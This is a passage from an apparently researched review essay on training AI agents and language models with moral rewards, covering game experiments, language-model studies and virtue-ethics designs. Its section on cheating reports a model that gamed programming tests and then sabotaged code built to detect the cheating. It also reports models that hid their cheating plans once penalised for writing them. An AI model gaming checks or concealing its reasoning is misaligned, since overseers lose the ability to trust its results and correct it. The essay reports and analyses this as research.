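The comparison with linear weights is less fair to the linear agent than Singh and colleagues suggest. They consider it generous to that agent, which has the highest return of the three. But the agent committed almost twice as many breaches per step as the other two, so we should expect its worst episodes to be worse. Its weight of 0.1 subtracts only 1 point for a kill, which gains 2.5 points. Another linear agent, with a worst tenth of 1.18, had a return of 32.9. A weight between those two settings would have made the comparison fairer and probably narrowed the gap.

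The Lagrangian agent is a better match, but in No Killing the difference is small. The margins of error for 1.04 and 1.14 just meet, although Singh and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. The difference was much larger in Sustainability, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 breaches with the budget and 3.73 with the Lagrangian method, at similar returns. That test has its own weakness, because the budget agent gained only about 1.1 points from a breach and lost 1 point for it, so it had little reason to use its allowance. One of the training runs also collapsed.

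Proportional Force was not a dilemma in practice, since even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance. It did expose a danger in learning the moral rule from examples. In a variant of the budget method, a neural network learned the rule from pairs of episodes labelled as better or worse. None of the labelled episodes for this dilemma contained more than one breach, and at high returns the network gave three breaches a higher score than one.

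The study is also limited to one game, and it counts a distant archer who is shooting at the agent as a creature the agent must not kill. The method of rewarding changes in the score is exact only with γ = 1. With the 0.99 used in most runs, it can shift returns by 3 or 4 points, which is more than the agent loses by complying at a budget of one. The study included no shield and no hard cap on breaches per episode.

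The budget adds little for a designer who wants no breaches at all. The plain penalty of 10, four times the gain from a kill, reduced killing to 1% of episodes, with a return of 31.8. The strict budget eliminated almost all of the remaining killing, with a return of 30.9. The budget is more useful when the designer can accept some breaches but not many at once.

Whether several harms in one episode are worse than the same number spread over many depends on the harm. Singh and colleagues rightly argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another, but killing two cows is the same loss whether it happens in one episode or two. The budget agent killed slightly more often per step than the Lagrangian agent, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths has no reason to prefer the budget agent. The case for a per-episode limit is stronger for wood, since a forest may recover from ten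 light harvests but not from one that strips it bare. A robot that works continuously has no natural episodes, so its designer would also have to decide when the allowance resets.

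## What happens when language models are trained on moral rewards?

Most of the agents described so far started training from scratch. A language model has already learned to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to follow instructions. It can read the rules of a game it has never played, and it has tendencies to cooperate or defect before it receives a moral reward.

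### What models do without moral training

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* measured these habits in nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, described either in neutral terms or through one of three business stories. In the first, two rival companies train language models, and either can win customers by using data that violates people's privacy. In the second, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the third, competitors choose between a cheap household cleaner that harms the environment and a safe one.

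All nine models cooperated more in the stories than in the neutral games. GPT-4o's cooperation rate, for example, rose from 20% to 68%. But average cooperation in the stories ranged from 76% for GPT-4o-mini to 8% for Qwen-3-235B. Every model cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Most models kept a contract with a partner more often than they protected users' privacy, although privacy violations hurt people outside the game.

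Lu and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-4o in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first and the other responds. As first mover, it cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for human players, and it hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Part of the gap may be because these were single games, whereas the other study used repeated games in which the model remembered recent rounds. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model's cooperation in one setting will carry over to another. GPT-4o also cooperated at high rates whether Lu and colleagues told it to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest with morality.

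### Rewarding a small model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to change such habits with the rewards from their earlier work. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each prompt shows a table of payoffs and both players' previous moves, and the model must choose "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never names the game or uses the words "cooperate" and "defect", so that the model can't simply repeat what it learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training text. The payoffs are those of the 2024 population study: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

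The prompt also includes a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score in points. The wording is the same for every reward, so a model trained on a moral reward learns to give a moral answer to a question about its own score.

Tennant and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers often use for language models. After each batch of rounds, PPO slightly raises the probability of answers that earned more than expected and slightly lowers the probability of those that earned less. An extra penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original ones, because the model could otherwise lose the ability to write sensible text. Training lasted 1,000 batches, with five rounds per batch against a tit-for-tat program or three against another learning model. The deontological penalty ξ was 3, and any answer other than the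 two permitted ones received a 6-point penalty. They repeated each experiment five times.

| Reward | What the model learned against tit for tat |
|---|---|
| Game payoff | To defect nearly 100% of the time |
| Deontological | To avoid defecting on a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and to cooperate in general |
| Utilitarian | To cooperate, so that both players cooperated |
| Game payoff plus deontological penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection on a cooperator |

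The selfish model's strategy was poor. Against tit for tat, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection earns 4 at most once and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is better for any discount factor above 1/3. The model probably learned to defect because PPO, as usually set up for language models, scores each answer separately, so the model gets no credit for how its move affects later rounds.

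The result for the combined reward follows from the formula if the model maximizes only the current round's reward. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in this game, whatever the other player does. A penalty of 3 therefore makes cooperating better after the other player has cooperated. Defecting is still better after a defection, so the model should itself play tit for tat. Each batch starts from a random pair of previous moves, which determines whether two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, keep defecting or take turns defecting. Averaged over the four possible starts, each player cooperates half the time and never breaches the norm.

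When two models learned at the same time, the selfish and deontological rewards produced results similar to those against tit for tat. Models with the utilitarian or combined reward defected slightly more often than they had against tit for tat.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the game payoff for 500 batches and then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this unlearning, meaning that the model changes its priorities rather than losing knowledge. Cooperation rose with both moral rewards, even when two models were learning together, but stayed below that of models given a moral reward from the start. This may be because the moral phase was only half as long.

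Tennant and colleagues report that in later tests these models played much like those with purely moral training. But they also report that the purely moral models came closer to the moral ideal than all the others, so the selfish phase seems to have had a lasting effect. The model had learned the selfish strategy in at most 2,500 rounds, so a more ingrained selfish habit from a model's original training might be harder to remove.

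### Four new games

A language model might learn a principle in one game and apply it in another, which a table of eight numbers can't do. Tennant and colleagues tested this with four games the models had not trained on. Two were versions of the Stag Hunt and Chicken (the Volunteer's Dilemma). In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers, so one earns 3 and the other 2 if they choose the same action, and both earn nothing otherwise. In the fourth, Defective Coordination, both players earn 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing if they differ. The opponent moved at random, and the actions had new names, "action3" and "action4".

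Moral regret is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the model got. The model with deontological training had very little deontological regret in any game. The utilitarian model did well in Chicken but worse in the three games that require coordination, and worst in Defective Coordination. It almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs.

The payoffs show how much of this was the model's fault. Against a random opponent, these are the average totals for the two players:

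| Game | Highest possible total | Always cooperating | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 |

In four of the five games, no strategy beats always cooperating. The utilitarian model had high regret in the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky because a random opponent often makes the highest total impossible to reach. The model truly failed only in Defective Coordination, where the pair lost 3 points a round because it ignored the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned to cooperate regardless, because cooperating was always right in the one game it trained on.

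In slides on the same work, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) conclude that norm-based policies generalise better than utilitarian ones. That is true by their measure, but the norm is also easier to follow, because it requires the same move in every game and a model can apply it without using the payoffs. The norm also transferred to Defective Coordination, where following it does harm. A model that keeps the norm there after its opponent has cooperated produces an average total of 1 instead of 4.

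The measure also can't distinguish following a norm from habitually choosing the same action. A model that always picks the first action has no deontological regret in any of the five games. The utilitarian model almost always picked the first action, and it scored as well on the norm as the model trained on that norm.

### A principle or a position in the table?

Further tests suggest that the models had partly learned the actions' labels and their positions in the payoff table. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate, so it appeared very moral, while the moral models appeared worse. When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfish model also looked more cooperative than the moral ones.

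The models performed well when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When the prompt was instead a story, without numbers, about two flatmates who could each clean the flat or wait for the other to do it, their choices were closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cooperating and the selfish one towards defecting. Training also affected responses to prompts that had no moral content. When asked to choose between "action3" and "action4" in an unspecified game, most models gave one of the two names over 80% of the time, although they had no basis for preferring it.

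In the new games, the deontological model mostly defected after the other player defected and almost never after the other player cooperated. It was therefore using the other player's last move, which is some evidence that it had learned more than a habit. Tennant and colleagues expect training on more varied games and prompts to make the learned values more general. Training with the names and the table in random order would be an easy first step.

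### Larger models

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Arth Singh, 2026) applies similar rewards to three larger models, two from the Gemma family and one from Meta's Llama family. One version adds a reward for moral acts to the game payoff. Another instead adds a score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the model's moral reasoning. Nobody has checked these scores against human moral judgments.

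The side effects differed between models. On 200 yes-or-no questions about common-sense morality and duty, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, fell from 78.0% correct to 66.5% after training with either moral reward. Training on the game payoff alone left it at 77.5%, so the moral part of the reward seems to be responsible. The two smaller models lost no accuracy. The largest model also made slightly more ethical choices in 30 short stories, so it had not become less moral in every respect. A few hundred rounds of a single game may have pulled its judgments towards a rule that doesn't fit most moral questions.

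Singh was mainly interested in attacks. Moral training made the largest model much better at resisting prompts to adopt an immoral persona, although prompts naming a ruthless fictional character still often worked.

### From games to moral dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained models on written dilemmas, which, unlike games, have no payoffs from which to calculate a reward. They took 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible acts. In one, a soldier can kill or spare a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to reason about every scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and recorded which act it favoured in each role. It favoured killing the wounded enemy as a utilitarian, and sparing him in the other two roles.

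They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, for each theory. Each copy reasons in writing, then chooses an act. It gets 3 points if the theory approves the act, −1 if the theory opposes it and −3 if its decision is unclear. It also gets 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. A copy that chooses an act the theory opposes can therefore get at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for an approved act with no keywords.

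The training method compares four answers to the same scenario and makes the better ones more likely. An and Du used 119 scenarios for training and 50 for testing, and the theories disagreed on all of them. They call the test scenarios out-of-distribution because the model had not trained on them, but both sets come from the same collection, so the test covers only new cases of the same kind.

To score a model, they first calculate s for each theory, the share of the acts approved by that theory that the model chooses. They then convert the three shares into alignment scores:

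score for a theory = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories)

The scores always add up to 1, and the temperature τ (tau) sets how strongly they magnify differences. These are the results:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

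A model's score depends on τ as well as on its choices, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. With τ = 0.2, a theory scores about 0.96 if its share is 80 percentage points above each of the others, and with τ = 0.1 a lead of 40 points is enough. No lead can exceed 100 points, so these scores require τ to be below about 0.24. If τ was the same throughout, the deontological model's share for deontology was at most 21 points above its share for utilitarianism, a much smaller change than the jump from 0.207 to 0.657 suggests.

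Each score is also the model's best at any point in training, measured on the test scenarios themselves. Choosing the peak this way favours lucky results, especially with only 50 scenarios. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined. The utilitarian result is more convincing, because that model improved fairly steadily and scored best at the end.

### Why virtue was harder

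Training on virtue ethics never raised the virtue score above its starting point of 0.586. An and Du think training had little effect because the model already preferred virtue-based choices. But by the same calculation as before, the starting lead was at most 25 points, so there was plenty of room for improvement. An initial preference also doesn't explain why the score fell.

The labels may be part of the problem. The utilitarian reasoning is about which act produces the most good, and the deontological reasoning is about obligations and things one should never do. The virtue reasoning is about what kind of person to be and what an act would show about one's character. In many of these scenarios, virtue reasoning could support either act, so Claude's choices may follow no pattern that a small model can learn from 119 examples. An and Du could test this by having Claude label the scenarios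 several times and checking how often its virtue labels changed.

### Teaching by worked example

Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour through supervised training, in which the model imitates correct answers instead of receiving rewards for its own choices. They calculated the best move in hundreds of versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma under two utility functions, the selfish one and the universalising one of Alger and Weibull with κ = 0.5. They then trained one copy of GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions for the selfish function and another copy on 400 for the universalising one. This method requires the designer to be able to solve each training problem in advance using the utility function.

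When the other player had cooperated first, the selfish copy never cooperated in return, while the universalising copy did so 89% of the time. Lu and colleagues estimated a κ of 0.41 for the universalising copy, close to the intended 0.5, and 0.17 for the selfish one, which should have had 0. The selfish copy mistakenly cooperated every time it moved first. In one game, given its stated beliefs about the other player, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect their training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was correct.

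They also tested the copies outside the games, asking each to rate its willingness to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. The selfish copy gave a rating of 20 out of 100 if a family member would be riding in the car and 87.5 if a coworker would. The universalising copy gave about 66 in both cases.

In the most revealing test, two copies of a model acted as competing sellers in a simulated market where the normal competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the prompts stressed long-run profit, pairs of universalising copies charged less than pairs of selfish ones or of the original GPT-4o, though still more than 1.47. When the prompts encouraged competition, they often charged less than 1.47.

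This is good for customers, but it is the opposite of what the formula recommends. The two sellers earn 67.5 together if both charge 1.93, compared with 44.6 if both charge 1.47. Asking "what if both of us did this?" therefore favours the monopoly price, and any κ above zero should push prices up. The utility function does not include customers' interests. The copy seems to have learned something broader from its examples, perhaps an association between morality and fair dealing that was already in GPT-4o. Here that led to a better result than the formula would have, but a designer who chose the formula to make the model's behaviour predictable would not have achieved that.

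### What developers do instead

Leading developers rely mainly on preference data and written principles. To produce preference data, people pick the better of two answers. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. The language model also learns from a reward function, but one that nobody wrote down and whose values are implicit in thousands of human choices.

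Written principles make the values explicit in ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The company's current constitution for its Claude models sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies largely on explaining values and on the model's good judgment. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Tennant and colleagues' slides group model specifications with Asimov's laws of robotics, as hard rules that generalise poorly. That description no longer fits OpenAI's document well, because the new version leaves more to the model's judgment in situations its instructions don't cover.

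Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used the same approach to teach moral theories. They wrote constitutions based on consequentialism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. For each constitution, a large model revised answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained a copy of Mistral-7B on 500 revised answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Each copy came to agree with the statements expected from its theory, though some more consistently than others. This happened even when all the revised answers concerned a single topic, such as harassment.

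The virtue-ethics constitution also worked, whereas An and Du's reward had failed. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Del Pinal and colleagues measured which statements their models would endorse. A model can endorse a statement about striving for honesty and courage without choosing the honest or courageous act in a dilemma.

A developer may not have to choose one moral theory during training. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a method that lets a user set weights for utilitarianism and deontology that add up to 1, like the mixing weight β, and then edits the model's internal states as it generates text.

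### Formulas compared with current practice

Tennant and colleagues argue that explicit moral rewards could be more transparent and cheaper than preference data. They are certainly more transparent. Anyone can read the utilitarian formula, calculate which action it rewards most in a new game, and object to it, which isn't possible with a network trained on other people's choices. Written principles fall in between, because anyone can read them but people may disagree about what "care" requires in a given case.

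A transparent reward does not show what a model has learned from it. Tennant and colleagues knew exactly what they had rewarded, but they needed a series of extra tests to find out that the model had partly learned the order of a table. The reward formula was clear enough that they could use it to work out the right answer in each test.

The main weakness of formulas, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, is their limited coverage. Someone has to define the reward for each environment, whereas people can compare two answers on any subject. If a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful, there are no payoffs to add up and no previous move to check. An and Du extended moral rewards to such questions only by having another language model decide which act each theory approves. This makes the method similar to Constitutional AI, and the reward is only as clear and reliable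 as that model's labels. Formulas are better suited to settings where an agent's effects are measurable, such as setting prices or dividing a budget, and where the designer can check that the sum includes everyone affected.

Training with reward formulas can take few resources. Tennant and colleagues needed no human raters, and each training run fitted on a single graphics processor. Training on written principles can also avoid the need for raters, and Del Pinal and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per model. A fair comparison would include the work of designing a reward for every environment and testing for side effects like the one in Singh's largest model. Tennant and colleagues did not train a model on preference data for comparison. They started from a Gemma model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so their experiments tested moral rewards as an addition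 to current practice, not a replacement for it.

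## Can reward training produce a virtue, or only virtuous acts?

A person can do a just act without being just. Aristotle compares this to writing a grammatical sentence by luck or with a teacher's help, which doesn't make anyone a grammarian. For an act to show virtue, he says, the person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and lasting character. They also need practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle thought young people lack it because it takes experience.

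A lasting tendency to act well is therefore not enough to be a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* entry contrasts a virtue with a habit, such as drinking tea, and calls honesty "multi-track" because it involves emotions and much else as well as honest acts. For example, an honest person refuses to lie and is also uneasy when a friend's lie succeeds.

The kind agent of 2023 gets 5 points for cooperating, whatever the reason. In a version of Kant's example of the honest shopkeeper, one shopkeeper gives the right change because customers are owed it, and another because cheats lose business. As long as every customer counts the change, the two act alike and would get the same rewards, so training has no basis for favouring the first. They act differently only when a customer can't count, such as a small child. A designer could add such customers to the training,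 but there will always be policies that agree in every training situation and differ in some other one.

The distinction hardly matters for an agent with a table of eight numbers, because the table covers every situation the agent can meet. A neural network meets situations it never trained on, and its behavior in them depends on what it has learned.

### Cheating, and learning the wrong aim

Machine-learning researchers raise their own version of the objection, that training selects whatever behaviour scores well. An agent may game the reward by scoring well in a way the designer didn't want. Or it may behave well in training while learning to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. The utilitarian language model of 2025, which learned to cooperate whatever the payoffs, seems to have done this.

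In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that normally means success. They then rewarded the model for passing such tests. As soon as it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

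This evidence does not fully support either side of the debate. Reward training produced something broader than the rewarded acts and more like a character trait, though a bad one. But similar acts with the same rewards led to different traits depending on how the prompt described the acts, so the reward alone did not determine the agent's character.

A designer might try to reward good motives as well as good acts. An and Du did something similar by giving their models points for using a moral theory's keywords. But such a reward depends on the reasons an agent writes down, which may not be the ones it acts on. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing out its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning the plans.

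### Courage on five islands

Some designers have tried to build the missing parts of virtue into the agent. Stenseke's simulated agents live in BridgeWorld, a world of five islands. Each day, 100 agents cross bridges from the central island to look for food, which grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. Agents can share food with one another. Each agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way. An agent that falls in drowns unless another agent that crossed the same bridge rescues it, and a failed rescue kills both.

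Each agent has separate scores for courage, generosity and honesty, each between −1 and +1. An agent that knows where the food is tells the truth if its honesty is above zero and lies if it is below. Courage allows finer distinctions because it is compared with the strength of the current, which varies randomly between −1 and +1. An agent attempts a rescue only if its courage is higher than the current. The act is still all or nothing, but a moderately courageous agent attempts it only when the danger is moderate or low.

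We calculate that a courage of exactly 0 would save the most lives. The chance that a rescue fails rises evenly from 0% in the weakest current to 100% in the strongest. At a current strength of 0, it is 50%, so an attempt loses one life on average, the same as ignoring the call. Rescues are therefore worth attempting only in currents below 0. Agents with a courage of 0 would lose an average of 0.75 lives per fall when somebody is near enough to help. Agents with a courage of +1, which attempt every rescue, would lose an average of one, as many as agents that never help.

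Learning moves these numbers up or down according to what an agent counts as success. Stenseke compared several versions, with these average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 days:

| What the agent counts as success | Learning from its own acts | Also copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise without blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A selfish-selfless hybrid | 1.84 | 1.80 |

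Agents that did not learn had a death rate of 2.45, apparently on the same scale as Stenseke's graphs, which divide daily deaths by five. Their virtues still changed over the generations, because new agents inherited the average of two living agents' virtues, and the most self-sacrificing agents tended to die before they could pass theirs on.

Praise did only a little better than this, which Stenseke attributes partly to reckless rescues and excessive giving. Agents earn praise for attempting a rescue in any current, and the calculation shows that if this pushes their courage all the way to +1, the benefit of rescuing disappears. The fixed kindness reward has the same fault, since it too ignores the situation. The selfish-selfless hybrid did best, which fits Stenseke's view that the agents can prosper as a group only if they balance altruism and self-interest.

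Exemplars are people whose character others try to copy, and many virtue ethicists think they are essential to moral education. In BridgeWorld, each agent meets another at random each day. If both have the same idea of success and the other has achieved more of it, the agent copies all three of the other's virtues. Copying helped the hybrid slightly, made the praise-seeking agents slightly worse and raised the selfish agents' death rate by a third. Selfish agents copy those who have been more successful at being selfish, so copying can only spread whatever the agents already count as success.

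Copying may also spread traits that had nothing to do with the exemplar's success. Selfish agents neither gain nor lose by telling others the truth about food, but an agent that copies a high scorer also copies its honesty or dishonesty. A whole population could settle on lying by accident. This would fit the results for selfish agents with exemplars, which varied far more between runs than any others, though Stenseke doesn't test this explanation.

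Stenseke considers the objection that this approach is really consequentialism, because outcomes train the virtues, and replies that outcomes guide the learning while the agent's character produces the acts. The same is true of the utilitarian agent, since outcomes fill in its table and the table then produces its acts. A better defence is that a single number for courage governs every rescue, so changing it changes how the agent acts across a range of dangers. That makes it closer to a disposition than a set of separate entries for separate situations.

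Practical wisdom is mostly absent. Stenseke's general design includes a network for recognising which virtue a situation calls for, but in BridgeWorld the program assigns every drowning to courage and every beggar to generosity. Stenseke acknowledges that the agents never face a conflict between virtues.

### A virtuous policy to stay close to

Vishwanath and colleagues argue that something besides the reward function has to encourage virtue, or the agent will just be a consequentialist. Their version of policy regularisation, called affinity-based learning, uses a reference policy that says how often a virtuous agent would choose each act. Training then maximises:

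J = expected reward − λL

L = average over all acts of (agent's probability of the act − reference probability)²

The weight λ sets how strongly training pulls the agent towards the reference policy. It stays fixed, unlike the λ in the Lagrangian method, which is a self-adjusting penalty.

Their main example is based on *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border inspector who checks travellers' documents. The inspector earns a salary for correct decisions, has a family to feed and keep warm, and is sometimes offered a bribe. The reference policy might favour honesty 95% of the time.

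Suppose the inspector can only accept or refuse, a bribe is worth g points more than refusing it, and p is the probability of refusing. L is then (p − 0.95)². Raising p a little loses reward at a rate of g and reduces the penalty at a rate of 2λ(0.95 − p). The best policy is where the two rates are equal:

p = 0.95 − g / 2λ

With λ = 5, the inspector refuses 85% of bribes worth 1 point and 55% of bribes worth 4 points. With λ = 100, it refuses about 93% of bribes worth 4 points.

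Ghasemi and Crowley report an experiment with a simplified version of the game. The agent chose the virtuous act more often as λ rose, and came close to the reference frequency when λ was large, whether the risk of arrest was high or low. The experiment shows that the method works as designed, which the formula already implies.

The result is probably not honesty, because an inspector who gains from bribes will accept at least one in 20, however large λ is. The penalty also compares average frequencies over all situations, so an inspector could satisfy it by refusing the 95 smallest bribes in every 100 and taking the five largest. Raising the reference refusal rate to 100% would remove both problems, but the reference policy would then be the norm "never take a bribe", and λ would set the penalty for breaking it.

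Vishwanath and colleagues suggest letting the reference depend on the situation. In their example, the agent might consider bravery half the time when a relative is sick, and more often when a relative is dying. A person would have to supply the practical wisdom in this design by deciding what is right in each kind of case.

The reference policy therefore mostly moves the moral choice to another part of the design. The designer now decides how often the agent should be honest instead of how many points an honest act is worth, and λ still sets how much honesty counts relative to everything else. The change does help, because a frequency is easier to understand than a number of points, and the squared penalty can make a mixture of acts score higher than either act alone, which a fixed reward for each act can't do. But the agent still maximises one number. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any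 design of this kind can avoid that, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

### Gentleness in Fog of Love

In *Fog of Love*, Vishwanath and Omlin (2026) tried the method in a richer game, based on a board game about a couple. Each player has secret targets for some of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Both also need 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship. In each of 100 scenes, the players choose among three options that raise or lower their traits, and they usually gain satisfaction if they choose the same one. The agents' ordinary reward comes from choosing options that move them towards their targets.

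The reference policy for an agent with an affinity for gentleness changes from scene to scene. If an option would move the agent's gentleness towards its target, the policy gives that option a probability of 60% and the others 20% each. Once the agent reaches the target, the policy stops favouring such options. With λ = 5, agents trained this way reached the target for their favoured trait 98% or 99% of the time, compared with a little over 50% for ordinary agents.

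This is a large effect on the favoured trait, but the improvement in the players' overall success has a simpler explanation:

| Reference policy | Share of all goals reached |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Favours one chosen trait for each player | 58–63% |
| Favours all three options equally | 57% |
| Each player favours a different fixed option | 36–49% |
| Both players favour the same fixed option | 52%, 68% and 69% |

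A reference with no moral content, which spreads choices evenly, did nearly as well as one that favoured a trait. Two players who both leaned towards option 1, or both towards option 2, did best. Vishwanath and Omlin explain that such players often match, which satisfies the relationship goal. A couple can therefore score well because both partners keep choosing the same option, even if neither pays any attention to the other. Nobody trained these agents to cheat, but they can still score well on a measure of good conduct without the conduct it is supposed to measure.

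Vishwanath and Omlin raised λ to 1,000 to get agents that reliably reached the satisfaction goal. Success on that goal rose from 8% to 95%, while the average reward fell from 29.7 to −8.0. They interpret this as the agent preferring the relationship to its own reward. But with λ that high, the reward hardly counts, so the designers had already made that choice for the agent.

The targets are also random and can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a player has to reach −3 for gentleness, so becoming less gentle counts as success. Vishwanath and Omlin defend their use of the word "virtue" by citing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to social practices, as strategic imagination belongs to chess. They add that present-day AI can't reflect on whether its virtues are put to good use, and they leave that judgment to its makers. But MacIntyre also held that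 a virtue helps people achieve what is worthwhile in a practice. An agent that pursues harshness as readily as gentleness has learned to hit targets, a skill that could serve either end.

### Swapping partners and reversing incentives

Ghasemi and Crowley (December 2025) propose that agents learn partly by watching others. The exemplars can be imperfect, such as human demonstrations or a simple program that avoids clearly harmful acts. The agent starts from this rough guidance and refines it through its own experience. This is realistic, since children also learn from imperfect parents. But the agent needs some way to identify its exemplars' faults, and if it uses its own reward to do this, the original problem returns. BridgeWorld shows what can happen when exemplars are chosen for their success under a poor reward.

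Ghasemi and Crowley also propose two tests, which they have not run. In a partner swap, the agent meets partners it did not train with. In an incentive flip, the designer changes the payoffs so that good conduct leaves the agent worse off. A virtue should persist through both changes. We can predict that the kind agent of 2023 would pass both tests perfectly, because it cooperates with everyone and its reward contains no payoffs. It would also pass if cooperating began to hurt its partner.

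The tests are better at detecting rigidity than virtue, because a virtuous person's behaviour should change when morally relevant facts change. A fairer test would check both that an honest inspector acts the same when the bribe doubles and that a kind player acts differently when "cooperating" means helping a partner overcharge customers. The kind agent and the utilitarian language model would both fail the second part.

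The result also depends on whether the agent keeps learning during the test. If learning has stopped, an agent that can't observe the payoffs will pass an incentive flip automatically, even if it is selfish and cooperated only because cooperation used to pay. If learning continues and the flip changes the reward itself, almost any reward learner will eventually fail. With the learning rate of 0.01 used in 2023, an entry's old value accounts for 37% of its new value after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. The designer's choice of learning rate therefore largely determines how long the "character" lasts. A useful report would give the number of updates it takes to change the agent's conduct and compare it with the number for agents trained in other ways.

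People might not pass such tests either. *Virtues and vices* (Hurka, 2020) describes a challenge from situationist psychology, which holds that trivial features of a situation explain more of our behaviour than we think, and character less. In a 1973 experiment, students training for the ministry passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those in no hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. Defenders of virtue ethics question the evidence or say that it doesn't affect their philosophical claims, for instance because virtue might be rare. But it would be odd to conclude that a machine lacks a virtue because it fails a test that most decent people would fail too.

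An agent that passed the fairer tests would have shown that it responds to the right features of a situation, which a habit like drinking tea does not require. That could be enough to count as a virtue for Vishwanath and Omlin, who ask only for "functional morality", judged by what a system perceives and does. Aristotle would require more, because someone could respond to all the right features in order to be admired. Further tests, especially ones where nobody seems to be watching, could make this motive less likely but never rule it out, just as we cannot rule it out in people we call honest.

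### How people become virtuous

The best reply to the objection comes from Aristotle. In Peped's *ORIGINAL TEXT Nicomachean Ethics* (2008), an online copy of Book II, he says that moral virtue "comes about as a result of habit". We are not born with it but can acquire it, whereas a stone cannot be trained to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. People become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building, and he describes punishment as a kind of cure. If rewards and corrections can help a child begin to become virtuous, then learning from rewards does not by itself show that an agent lacks virtue.

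Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, argue that reinforcement learning fits virtue ethics better than utilitarianism, which has no account of learning. They see the main difficulty as specifying a reward for *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. Stenseke avoids this difficulty by treating praise or survival as flourishing for artificial agents, but Aristotle rejected honour as the highest good, partly because it depends on the people who give it.

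A child's training is also meant to change the child's reasons for acting. MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who gets candy for playing chess and more candy for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to enjoy what chess itself offers, and will then see that cheating defeats the purpose of playing. Aristotle similarly holds that someone who acts generously but hates parting with the money is not yet generous.

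The Q-learning agents never come to value virtuous acts for their own sake, because they choose each move only by the points they expect from it. A language model trained with PPO is harder to judge. PPO makes some answers more likely, and the model keeps giving them after the rewards stop, without having to expect any. The model was also trained on a great deal of writing about why people value honesty and kindness, so PPO has at least something to strengthen besides the pursuit of points.

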